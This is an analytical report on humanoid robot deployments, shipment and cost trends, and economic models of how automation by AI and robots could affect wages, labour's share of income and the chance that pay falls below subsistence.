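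Huxiu reports that in Figure's trial at BMW, robots ran for more than 1,250 hours, moved over 90,000 sheet-metal parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Those hours cover the whole project and equal about seven and a half months of one person's full-time work. Figure's targets were an 84-second cycle, more than 99 percent of parts placed correctly and no human interventions during a shift. At the trial's average of 72 parts an hour, a robot that only just reached 99 percent would misplace about seven parts in a ten-hour shift. Someone would have to intervene unless the robot could correct its mistakes itself, so the target of no interventions is much harder to meet than the accuracy target.

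Robotera's parcel robots in Shenzhen needed about half a year of tuning to get from 100 items an hour to 1,200. Huxiu attributes the slow start to conditions missing from the company's own tests, such as dim, reflective lighting and a stream of soft bags and oddly shaped items. The robots also lost their connections and froze. Their main shift ran from 7 p.m. to 2 a.m., or at most 49 hours a week. At Agility's prices, a purchased Digit working those hours would fall just short of breaking even. Some of Robotera's other sites run two shifts, or three at busy times.

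These records show that humanoids can do real industrial work. But outsiders cannot calculate whether any project saved its customer money, because none has published its price, uptime, human interventions and savings together.

Charging is a smaller problem than wear, because a customer can plan around the roughly 15 hours a week that Digit spends charging. With advanced hands that last less than a year, a robot with a five-year life would need at least five sets. Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. A two-fingered gripper avoids much of this problem because it has fewer parts to break, but it is less dexterous.

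A walking humanoid balances using powerful motors, and if it falls, its legs can swing hard enough to injure people nearby. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-size one. A robot twice as tall as today's small humanoids would weigh about eight times as much, so the apparent safety of the small ones is poor evidence that larger ones are safe. In a comment on his essay, someone apparently writing for Agility said the company keeps its robots physically separate from workers and was developing one that could safely leave its enclosure. Until such robots exist, employers have to rearrange the workplace around the humanoid, which removes part of the reason for buying a human-shaped machine.

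Holson considers reliability and safety the biggest remaining obstacles. He told Scientific American that a robot may fail when someone changes the table, the lighting or the sock. Each step towards working in more situations, he said, seems to take ten times as much data. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024. Warehouse robots may become reliable and safe sooner than home robots, because a warehouse's owner can control the lighting and keep visitors out.

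### How many robots there are

Estimates of how many humanoid robots were shipped or installed in 2025 range from just over 13,000 shipments (the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune, 2026) to 16,000 installations (Counterpoint Research, *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000, while Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most.

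Humanoid robot shipments then grew quickly. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly 300 percent more than a year earlier, and expected over 50,000 for the year. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a lower figure of about 19,100 for the same six months. According to Yicai's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026), another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, bringing Counterpoint's nine-month total to more than 38,000.

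Most of these machines don't replace factory workers. According to Counterpoint Research, entertainment, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent and warehousing for 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode reports a share of over 70 percent for industrial and commercial uses, but "commercial" can include a robot that greets customers in a shop. Yicai notes that much of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. Counterpoint Research forecasts that logistics, manufacturing and car making will account for 72 percent of installations in 2027, which would require a very large change in who buys humanoids in little more than a year.

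The robots now selling in large numbers are also much cheaper than Digit. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and earned about $300 million in revenue, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If all of that revenue came from those humanoids, their average price was about $31,000, less than a sixth of Digit's. This is good evidence that companies can build humanoids cheaply, but a robot that performs in a theme park doesn't have to meet a car plant's standards.

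Even with fast growth, there would be few robots compared with workers. IDC (2026), a market research firm, forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids by 2030. If each matched a person's pace for 120 hours a week, 510,000 robots would do the work of about 1.5 million full-time employees, fewer than Qatar's 2.2 million economically active people. If each worked one shift at half a person's pace, they would do the work of about 255,000.

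### How fast costs fall as output grows

Manufacturers tend to cut costs as they gain experience. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles:

Cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1/2)^(n ÷ d)

Here d is the number of doublings it takes to halve the cost. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) collects estimates of d from other industries. They are 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 2 to 5 for a group of mostly electrical industries, 1 to 10 for chemicals and about 3 for the whole economy. The investment firm ARK Invest puts d at 1 for robots but has not provided its raw data, and Forethought knows of no trustworthy estimate for them.

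Suppose that manufacturers have built 50,000 humanoids so far, roughly the total for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, and that each costs $100,000 to make. Cutting the cost to $25,000 means halving it twice. If the cost halves each time cumulative output doubles, output has to double twice, to 200,000. If each halving takes 2.5 doublings, output has to double five times, to 1.6 million.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling | Total robots built when cost reaches $25,000 |
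|---|---|---|
| 1 (ARK Invest's figure for robots) | 50% | 200,000 |
| 2.5 (slowest hardware estimate) | 24% | 1.6 million |
| 3 (whole economy) | 21% | 3.2 million |
| 5 (slowest estimate for mostly electrical industries) | 13% | 51 million |

At 510,000 robots a year, the industry would take about three years to reach 1.6 million, about six to reach 3.2 million and a century to reach 51 million. Forecasts of cheap humanoids therefore depend heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

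The example may overstate how much manufacturers still have to learn. If humanoids use mostly the same motors, batteries and electronics as cars, factories already have long experience making many of the parts, and building another 50,000 robots would add little to it. Specialised parts such as hands could get cheaper by more. Putting more robots to work could also make them more dexterous and reliable, if their makers can learn from recordings of failures.

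### Machines that leave a person to do the rest

Employers can use robots before a humanoid can do a whole job. Warehouses already use arms with suction cups to pick up parcels, and Brooks notes that soft shipping packages and suction grippers have developed together. Companies adapted the packages so that the machines didn't need fingers. Similarly, Binder notes that engineers could mount tools directly on a robot's arm instead of building a hand to grip them.

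The case for humanoids is that they could take over existing jobs without such changes. Older industrial arms were strong and precise, but programming every motion in advance was very expensive. Better AI would remove much of that expense for arms and wheeled machines as well as humanoids. Brooks, who has a stake because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, expects the "humanoids" of 15 years from now to have wheels, one to three arms, and often grippers or suction cups instead of hands. If he is right, counts of humanoids will understate how much physical work machines are taking over.

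Specialised machines can displace many people without making the last few unnecessary. A warehouse with ten packers might buy a machine that can pack 80 percent of its orders. Eight packers could lose their jobs, and the other two would handle items too soft, heavy or oddly shaped for the machine. If those two walked out, a fifth of the orders would go unpacked, and all packing would soon stop if they were also the ones who cleared the machine's jams.

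*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara 2025) applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. It modifies Restrepo's model, in which machines eventually do all bottleneck work, by making physical tasks far harder to automate than cognitive ones. If machines can never do some essential physical task, workers keep a constant share of national income however much computing power there is. If automating the task only requires a very large amount of computing power, people keep doing it until that much is available. In a numerical example where computing power grows 22 percent a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92.

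The 92 years should not be taken as a forecast. Bara puts world computing capacity at 10²² FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but uses that number as the total for a year. Counting every second of the year cuts the wait for physical automation to about six years. The example also includes only as much labour as about half a million full-time workers would do, and a realistic amount would lengthen the wait again. Computing power is the only obstacle in the model, but Robotera's engineers also had to deal with bad lighting and lost connections.

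## What people earn when machines can do every job

If a robot can pack boxes for $13 an hour, no employer will pay a packer $20. The wage ceiling is the most an employer will pay a person for work that a machine can also do, and it depends on the cost of the machine's work, not on the value of the work to the customer. If a machine could perform a surgeon's operations for $50 an hour, that would be the surgeon's ceiling, however many lives the operations saved. Pay can also be lower than the ceiling, as when a barber works for $25 and the robot costs $40.

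A low ceiling on wages in one job does limited harm to workers who can move to another. Once machines can do nearly every job, wages depend on how many machines there are and on whether any work remains that only people can do.

### Crowding into the last tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they measure mainly by how much computation a machine needs for each. At any moment, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the rest. That level rises as computing improves. In the tasks machines can do, a unit of machinery and a worker are interchangeable. The economy needs every task, and extra output from one is a poor replacement for missing output from another.

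Imagine an economy with 100 such tasks, 100 equally skilled workers and 900 machines.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines per automated task | Workers per remaining task |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 11.25 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 95 | 9.5 | 20 |

When machines can do 80 of 100 tasks, human work is the scarcer input, so a worker earns more than a machine. At 90 tasks, the two are equally plentiful and earn the same. At 95, there are too many workers for the five remaining tasks, so half of them return to tasks machines already do and earn what a machine earns. Because any worker could replace any other, everyone's pay falls to that level, even though machines still can't do five of the tasks.

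Wages can collapse before full automation. The collapse is complete when the automated share of tasks reaches K ÷ (K + L), where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. Before that, automation can raise wages, because it puts plentiful machines to work and frees people for the tasks that limit output. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before automation reaches 91 percent.

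Building more machines delays the collapse. With 9,900 machines instead of 900, it would come when 99 tasks had been automated. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Automation leaves people fewer tasks, while investment makes human work scarce again by adding machines that depend on it.

If complex tasks never run out, investment in machines can keep wages rising. Under Korinek and Suh's illustrative parameters, the stock of machines can eventually grow by 18 percent a year, so wages rise forever as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks more slowly than that. In their business-as-usual scenario, the share shrinks by 1 percent a year and wages grow by about 2 percent. If it shrank by 20 percent a year, wages would fall to the machine's level, even though some tasks would always be left to people.

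But the tasks that only people can do may well run out, because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. Once machines can do the most complex human task, further investment no longer helps workers, since each new machine competes with them at every task. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In the five-year case, wages collapse after about three years. Their parameters imply that the wage ends at a little over a third of its starting level and stays there while output grows by 18 percent a year. In another scenario, a burst of automation leaves many difficult tasks that machines can't yet do. Wages collapse but begin to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

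The outlook for wages is worse if production depends on a fixed resource such as land or minerals, because this slows investment. If the resource accounts for 10 percent of production, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine. Workers could benefit if automated research raised the productivity of both people and machines, or if societies reserved some jobs, such as judge or priest, for humans. Reserved jobs would support wages in general only if there were enough of them to keep labour scarce.

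### An hour of work, priced in computing power

Restrepo describes the same ceiling with an equation for the amount of each kind of work that gets done:

X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of work, L is the hours people put in, Q is the computing power (compute) assigned to the work, and α is the compute needed to replicate one hour of human work. For physical work, Q also includes the energy the machines use.

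If an hour of accounting takes 100 units of compute and a unit costs 20 cents, a firm can get that hour from a machine for $20. An accountant who asks for $25 loses the work. If accountants charge only $15, firms that use machines for accounting will hire people instead, and will bid up their pay until it reaches $20. As long as machines do some of the accounting, therefore:

Wage = α × price of compute

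People who can do several kinds of work will choose the one that saves the most compute. If nursing takes 150 units of compute an hour and data entry takes 10, then at $0.20 a unit, someone who can do both will earn $30 an hour as a nurse instead of $2 as a clerk. Because of Moravec's paradox, the best-paid work might often be physical.

The price of compute is what another unit would add to output in its best use, which can be far more than a chip costs to make. In Restrepo's model, this price eventually becomes constant, because once compute can do everything that growth requires, each additional unit adds as much to output as the one before. The wage then stops rising, however much the economy grows.

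Better software can lower a worker's wage, but only if it improves faster at that worker's job than at other jobs. If the compute needed for accounting halved while other work stayed the same, accountants' pay would fall from $20 to $10. If it halved for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and its price would double, so accountants would still earn $20. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a "Codifier's Curse," in which experienced professionals turn their know-how into training data for the systems that replace them. This could lower their pay by making software improve faster at their jobs than at others.

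Restrepo expects machines to take on all bottleneck work eventually. If only people could produce energy, for example, their fixed number of hours would limit growth in the rest of the economy. The price of energy would rise until it became profitable to use compute to produce it. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without stopping growth or becoming extremely expensive. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics. If replicating an hour of a potter's work took 1,000 units of compute, or $200, and potters earned $30 an hour, automating pottery would not be worthwhile. Potters could keep their jobs indefinitely, but their pay could never rise above $200 an hour.

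### Why the labour share can vanish while wages hold

Suppose 100 workers can each do as much work as 100 units of compute, so together they equal 10,000 units. Machines can do all the same work, so output is proportional to the sum of the workers' units and the machines' units.

| Units of compute | Hourly wage | Labour share | Output lost if everyone stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20 | 50% | 50% |
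| 90,000 | $20 | 10% | 10% |
| 990,000 | $20 | 1% | 1% |

The wage never changes, but the labour share tends to zero because compute keeps growing and the number of workers doesn't. The last two columns match because each worker's pay now equals what the economy would lose without that worker, no matter how many others leave. The labour share therefore equals the share of output that would be lost if everyone stopped working. This is what Restrepo means by writing that people "would not be missed", even if they still have jobs and decent pay.

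On Restrepo's figures, that world is a long way off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second and that of a single human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers, so computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them. Brain capacity may be a poor guide to α, though, since a program that does accounts doesn't need to imitate everything an accountant's brain does.

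Restrepo also proves that total wages will be at least as high as they were before AGI. Suppose a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI, where they worked as people did before. If they produced more there than they earn in the AGI economy, employers would profit by setting up such zones, so in a competitive market their current wages must at least match what they would produce in the zone. The proof assumes that the zone doesn't need land, minerals or anything else that the AGI economy would compete for.

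The proof compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power at all, so it doesn't show that wages would rise from today's level. Someone might earn $10 an hour without computers, $40 with today's and $20 after full automation. That fits the proof, even though full automation would halve the person's present pay. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model, the wage under full automation equals the wage in an economy that has automated nothing. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

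How wages reach their final level depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate each job gradually and workers have time to move. If the obstacle is software, a program that can do the last human task in an occupation may appear suddenly, and pay drops at once from a scarcity premium to the ceiling. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, points to data-centre construction workers as a possible example of such a premium. They earn about $81,800 a year on average, 32 percent more than other construction workers. An ordinary building boom would also raise their pay, so this is weak evidence for the model, but the gap gives an idea of how much such workers could lose if robots could do the work.

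### Work that machines might never take over

Thompson and colleagues question both of Restrepo's premises, that machines can do all valuable work and that compute keeps growing. They argue that a machine can't replace an athlete, because spectators care about human effort and achievement. Restrepo replies in *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of slides on the model, that human performers would have to compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that even an art everyone valued infinitely would support growing wages for only a few stars. Thompson and colleagues accept that growth could continue even if machines can't do everything, as long as they can do enough.

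A larger group of workers might benefit from the way spending changes as people get richer. Thompson and colleagues point out that consumers shift towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment, a shift that Restrepo's model excludes by assuming that everything scales up in proportion. If customers also insisted on human nurses and teachers, demand for human work could grow with the economy, but nobody knows how many would insist once machines were cheaper and better.

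Compute may not grow forever either. Thompson and colleagues report that annual improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, although the graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer. The labour share reaches zero only if compute never stops growing. In the example of 100 workers, people would keep receiving a tenth of all income if compute stopped at 90,000 units.

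In Bara's numerical example, physical tasks are far costlier to automate than cognitive ones, and half of all spending goes to physical work. People therefore receive half of national income after machines have taken over cognitive tasks, and their wages grow by about 10 percent a year along with output. Bara reports a labour share of zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula, applied to the same numbers, gives about 17 percent in that year and less than 1 percent around year 115. Expensive physical tasks would delay the decline in labour's share of income and make it gradual, but wouldn't prevent it.

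Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make a stronger case for human wages. They treat tasks as weak links, meaning that a shortage of one limits total output however abundant the others become. If machines made every task in some part of the economy unlimited, output would be multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The GDP gain from making the output of one part of the economy unlimited depends on that part's share of GDP and on σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of one half. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Unlimited cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by 50 percent. The gain from cognitive labour is very sensitive to σ. It would be 14 percent if σ were one quarter and 238 percent if σ were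 three quarters.

By the same arithmetic, such a change could affect workers unevenly. Suppose physical labour also accounts for a third of GDP and displaced office workers can't switch to it. Total labour income would rise by 12.5 percent, but all of it would go to physical workers, whose combined pay would rise to 2.25 times its previous level. Pay for cognitive work would fall to zero. In practice many office workers would retrain, which would help them but hold down the pay of plumbers and nurses.

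Jones and Tonetti find three possible long-run outcomes. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100 percent. If people keep even a small set of tasks forever, capital's share falls to zero, because nearly everything else becomes so cheap that almost all spending goes to human work. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share stays near 37 percent. Bara finds that when people keep some tasks forever, labour's share stays constant instead of rising to 100 percent as it does in Jones and Tonetti. The results differ because Bara's economy always spends the same fraction on physical work, however expensive it becomes.

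The three paths look almost identical for the first 75 years. In 2040, output per person is only 4 percent above its previous trend. This slow timetable is the weakest part of the paper, which Jones and Tonetti call very preliminary. They fit the model to American data from 1950 to 2023 and used ChatGPT to estimate what share of tasks machines did. By that estimate, the share rose from 33 to 81 percent, or less than one percentage point a year. AI has moved much faster in some occupations. By March 2026, it already covered about three quarters of programmers' tasks, according to Anthropic's measure of AI use. The argument about weak links doesn't depend on the timetable, but it assumes there is some task that machines never learn.

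People could still earn money by checking the work of AI, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The paper predicts that pay for anything measurable will fall towards the cost of compute, however much training the job takes, while people who can verify results and accept liability for them will earn more. It also warns that there could be fewer of these people over time, because they learn their judgement in the junior jobs that AI takes over first.

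### Human teams and AI teams

All these models compare a person with a machine one task at a time, but most people work in organisations. In the theoretical Google DeepMind paper *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) imagine six coders who write badly, six writers who code badly and two coordinators who do both badly but help others work together. Each person can earn 0.25 outside the model's firms, and running one copy of an AI agent costs 1. A firm's output depends on its members' skills at the tasks and on coordination, which determines how large the firm can grow before it becomes less productive.

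| AI available | Coder's or writer's wage | Coordinator's wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| About as capable as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks, but not at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the second row, all fourteen people still have jobs, but coders and writers earn 30 percent less and coordinators 46 percent less because the AI lowers the price of what they produce. A coder still earns almost three times what an AI copy costs, because a team that combines specialists produces more than twice as much per member as a team of identical AI copies. The wage ceiling therefore depends on how many AI copies it would take to replace a person's contribution to the team, which can be several.

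In the third row, coordinators earn more than coders and writers because they can make very capable AI agents more productive. They lose this advantage if AI becomes so good at coordination that firms keep gaining as they grow. One giant AI firm then takes over the large market, some coordinators lose their jobs, and coders and writers keep working in a small niche market. At the threshold of superintelligence, where AI surpasses everyone at everything, no coordinators have work, though coders and writers still do. Imas and colleagues don't consider AI that improves beyond that point.

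People can lose their jobs gradually or suddenly, depending on how AI improves. In their model, Imas and colleagues raise what people can earn elsewhere to 1. If AI then gets better at tasks inside a firm that employs both people and AI, the number of human specialists at the firm falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero. If AI gets better at coordination instead, human-only firms survive until AI-only firms can undercut them, and specialist employment then drops from twelve to zero at once. Wages can also change because firms reorganise. In one example, coordinators' pay first rises as AI improves, because larger firms need more coordination, and later falls.

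Imas and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts, and the wages come from an invented economy of fourteen people. But the second row shows that pay can fall sharply even when the number of jobs is stable. This matters for interpreting the labour market of 2026, in which they see no big effect on employment, but leaner start-ups and steady or rising demand for experienced managers.

### A record low in the United States

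The labour share in American businesses outside farming fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010.

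Another official measure of the labour share also reached a low in the third quarter, when employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (all the income earned from production in the country). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The 52.8 and 49.6 percent figures cover different parts of the economy, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the labour share fell by three points in one quarter.

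AI can't have started this decline, though it may have contributed to the latest fall. The labour share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr, covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Chatbots came into wide use more than twenty years later.

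In the year to the second quarter of 2026, labour costs per unit of output rose by 1.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The labour share equals those costs divided by the price of a unit of output, so its latest fall means that prices rose faster than costs. Hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1 percent. Automation could raise profits in this way, but so could weak competition or workers' weak bargaining power.

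White-collar employment data don't settle the question either. Anthropic's study found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers exposed to AI, but even with completely stable employment, AI could be holding down their pay, as it does for the coders and writers in the model.

If everyone stopped working today, production would almost cease, even though the labour share is 52.8 percent. In Restrepo's final economy, output would fall only by labour's share. If Jones and Tonetti are right about weak links, the labour share could even rise while machines took over most tasks. Pay in the occupations where AI can already do most of the work would be a more direct test of whether the cost of compute puts a ceiling on wages. If programmers' wages fell towards the cost of the compute that could replace them, the ceiling would be at work, but a national figure that averages programmers with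 cooks and electricians could easily hide it.

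## Whether wages could fall below the cost of living

The subsistence wage is the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive, and it depends on the price of food, shelter and fuel. The wage ceiling can fall below it because the ceiling depends on the price of machine work instead. If a Digit robot in heavy use sets the ceiling at $13 an hour, a full-time worker can earn at most $26,000 a year. At $3 an hour, which is possible under Roland Berger's projections for the 2030s, the maximum is $6,000.

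Some prominent economists think people will always find useful work because they will always have a comparative advantage in something. Producers have a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. Someone who is worse than a machine at every job still has a comparative advantage in the job where they are least far behind.

### A machine that is better at both jobs

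Suppose a person and a machine can each spend the day growing food or weaving baskets.

| | Meals per day | Baskets per day | Meals given up per basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| Person | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Although the machine is far better at both jobs, the person has a comparative advantage in baskets, because the person gives up only half a meal to weave one, while the machine's owner gives up two. If they trade at one meal per basket, both gain. The person weaves all day and eats one meal instead of half a meal, and the owner gets a basket for one meal instead of two.

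But if the person needs three meals a day to survive, they will still starve. Bargaining can't help enough, because the owner will never give more than two meals for a basket. If the machine became ten times better at both jobs, the owner would still give up two meals to make a basket, so the limit would not change. If it became ten times better only at weaving, the owner would give up just 0.2 meals per basket. The person would then do better to grow food, and could get no more than half a meal a day.

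The theorem guarantees that trade leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be alone, but it doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to live on. The guarantee is valuable to a farmer whose own field yields three meals a day, because the farmer can refuse a bad offer and still eat. It is much less valuable to someone who has no land and could produce almost nothing alone.

### More workers on the same land

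Matthew Barnett, one of the authors of *Life after work*, argued in a January 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI that wages could fall this low. The argument uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Y, A, L and K again stand for output, technology, labour and capital. W is land, or any other essential resource that investment can't increase. The exponents a, b and c are the shares of income that go to labour, capital and land. Each extra worker adds less to output than the last, which lowers the wage unless something else in the formula grows too.

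In Barnett's argument, AGI adds to the supply of labour, L. At first, AI workers might multiply faster than the factories and railways they need. World computing capacity doubles every few years, but doubling the American rail network would take a huge planning effort. If labour's share of income were 60 percent and capital's 40 percent, ten times as many workers with the same capital would cut the wage by 60 percent. But AI workers could also build factories, and if capital grew tenfold as well, the wage would recover completely.

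As AI workers and their equipment multiply on a fixed amount of land and energy, each new worker adds less output, and wages fall. Better technology can make up for this, so Barnett thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years after AGI arrives. But technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, it can no longer offset the crowding, and wages fall.

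Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth pushed wages down only as far as subsistence. If wages fell further, people starved, and the shortage of workers raised them again. With AI workers, wages could fall below human subsistence and stay there, because the number of AI workers can keep growing as long as each copy earns enough to cover its own upkeep. That upkeep is mainly energy, which could cost much less than feeding a person.

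Barnett puts the chance that human wages will crash below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are personal guesses, not results of the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period in which people don't trust AI to manage things. They cover only wages, and Barnett is broadly optimistic, as in *Life after work*, that people could live on other income.

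*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* puts labour's average return at about twenty times subsistence, so wages would have to fall by 95 percent to reach subsistence. The formula can show how much crowding would cause that fall. The table assumes that technology does not change while the number of workers, including AI, and the stock of capital grow by the same multiple.

| Share of income going to land and energy | Wage after a thousandfold increase | Increase needed to reach subsistence |
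|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% of its starting level | 10 trillion-fold |
| 30% | 13% | 22,000-fold |
| 50% | 3% | 400-fold |

The table measures wages in goods of all kinds, most of which people can't eat. Wages fall much faster when measured in land, so crowding may be a less distant problem than it looks in the table at a 10 percent share. In this formula, the ratio of wages to rents depends only on how much land there is per worker. If AI multiplied the workforce by 100, an hour's pay would rent a hundredth as much land as before. Someone who had spent 1 percent of their pay on the land that grew their food would now have to spend all of it. Crops that needed less land per meal would help, but general technical progress wouldn't, because a rise in A increases wages and rents by the same proportion.

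### Cases where full automation raises wages

Even if a robot could do a skilled worker's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, the worker's pay need not fall, because electricity would become so valuable that power-plant owners could charge a lot for it. In February 2025 the economist Philip Trammell examined the common intuition that nobody would hire a person at a decent wage in that situation. The intuition leaves out the rise in the price of electricity.

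The result depends on whether machines replace people perfectly or still make them slightly more productive, and on whether doubling all labour and capital doubles output (constant returns to scale) or less than doubles it because something like land is fixed. The next table applies three of Trammell's formulas to an economy with one unit of labour, setting the wage at 100 when there is also one unit of machines.

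| Units of machines | Machines slightly complement people, constant returns | Machines replace people perfectly, constant returns | Machines replace people perfectly, decreasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 550 | 100 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 100 | 1.4 |

In the first case, wages rise fiftyfold even though labour's share of income falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. Barnett's argument depends on something like the third case. That column exaggerates the effect of land, because its formula effectively gives half of all income to the fixed resource. Trammell says natural resources currently earn a fairly small share of income, and he considers constant returns a reasonable approximation unless the economy changes greatly.

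Barnett commented on the analysis that these were almost exactly the conditions set out in the Epoch AI essay. When another reader objected that the two pieces left very different impressions, Barnett answered that they were consistent, but that he found the conditions for wages below subsistence fairly plausible. Trammell either thought those conditions less likely or had set aside the question of how likely they were. Barnett and Trammell therefore disagree mainly about how far the economy will expand before fixed resources limit its growth.

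Trammell also describes how wages could collapse without any shortage of land. Factory owners can spend money on tools for workers or on fully automated production lines. As the automated lines improve, they attract investment that would have bought tools, and workers become less productive. If capital's share of income in human production is one third, making automated production 100 times as productive cuts wages to a tenth. To keep wages steady, the technology that helps workers would have to improve about half as fast as the technology that replaces them. In a comment on the essay *learning more from horse employment history*, its author uses a similar model to suggest that human labour would eventually become obsolete if technology that helps workers improved by 1 or 2 percent a year and technology that replaces them improved by 10 percent or more. Trammell, replying to Barnett in the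 comments on his own analysis, wrote that this mechanism might make him more pessimistic than Barnett about wages.

The best-known theorem on the other side doesn't apply to Trammell's example. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) proves that, with constant returns, competitive markets and a steady interest rate, better technology must raise the real wage of at least one type of worker. Average wages also rise as long as investment goods, such as machines, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. If workers can move freely between occupations, all of them gain. But in Trammell's example the interest rate isn't steady, because the return on capital rises as automation improves. Caselli and Manning note that a rising interest rate could lower wages, as could a scarce material needed to build robots. The theorem also compares economies after they have fully adjusted,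 so it doesn't rule out a long slump in wages along the way.

Other models with constant returns also allow high wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would now raise average wages while lowering the labour share, though pay could fall in some sectors. Edhan and Hellman find that labour income can persist even as the last human tasks disappear, if investment or the technology that makes people more productive grows strongly enough.

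None of this determines where wages would settle. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation leaves the wage at a little over a third of its starting level. Trammell objects that this number comes from holding one parameter constant while machines become perfect substitutes for people, and that holding a different parameter constant could give almost any answer. He reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice.

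### Computing power with better things to do

Barnett also assumes that AI workers can multiply easily. The economics writer Noah Smith questions this in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that computing power will always be limited and that its owners will save it for the most valuable work.

In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Society gets $1,000 of value if the AI sees the patient and $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, so the doctor keeps the job even though the AI is better at it.

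Critics often reply that compute will become very cheap. In a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith answers that a richer society would find more valuable things to do with it, so using it for minor tasks would still be wasteful. His argument holds if something other than price limits the supply of compute. But if owners can provide another unit for $50, including chips, land and power, they will keep adding units until AI is doing both the engineering and the medicine, and competition will push the price of an AI appointment towards $50. If five appointments with the human doctor do as much good as one with the AI, the doctor can charge no more than $10 for each.

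*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a response to the original post, argues that Smith's model rests on simplifying assumptions that break down far from the conditions it was built for. The most important assumption is that the supply of compute is limited. Smith supports it by pointing out that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that chipmaking has bottlenecks that more energy alone wouldn't remove. This is a good reason to expect compute to stay scarce for a while, but it doesn't show that AI systems able to design and build chip factories would face the same limits.

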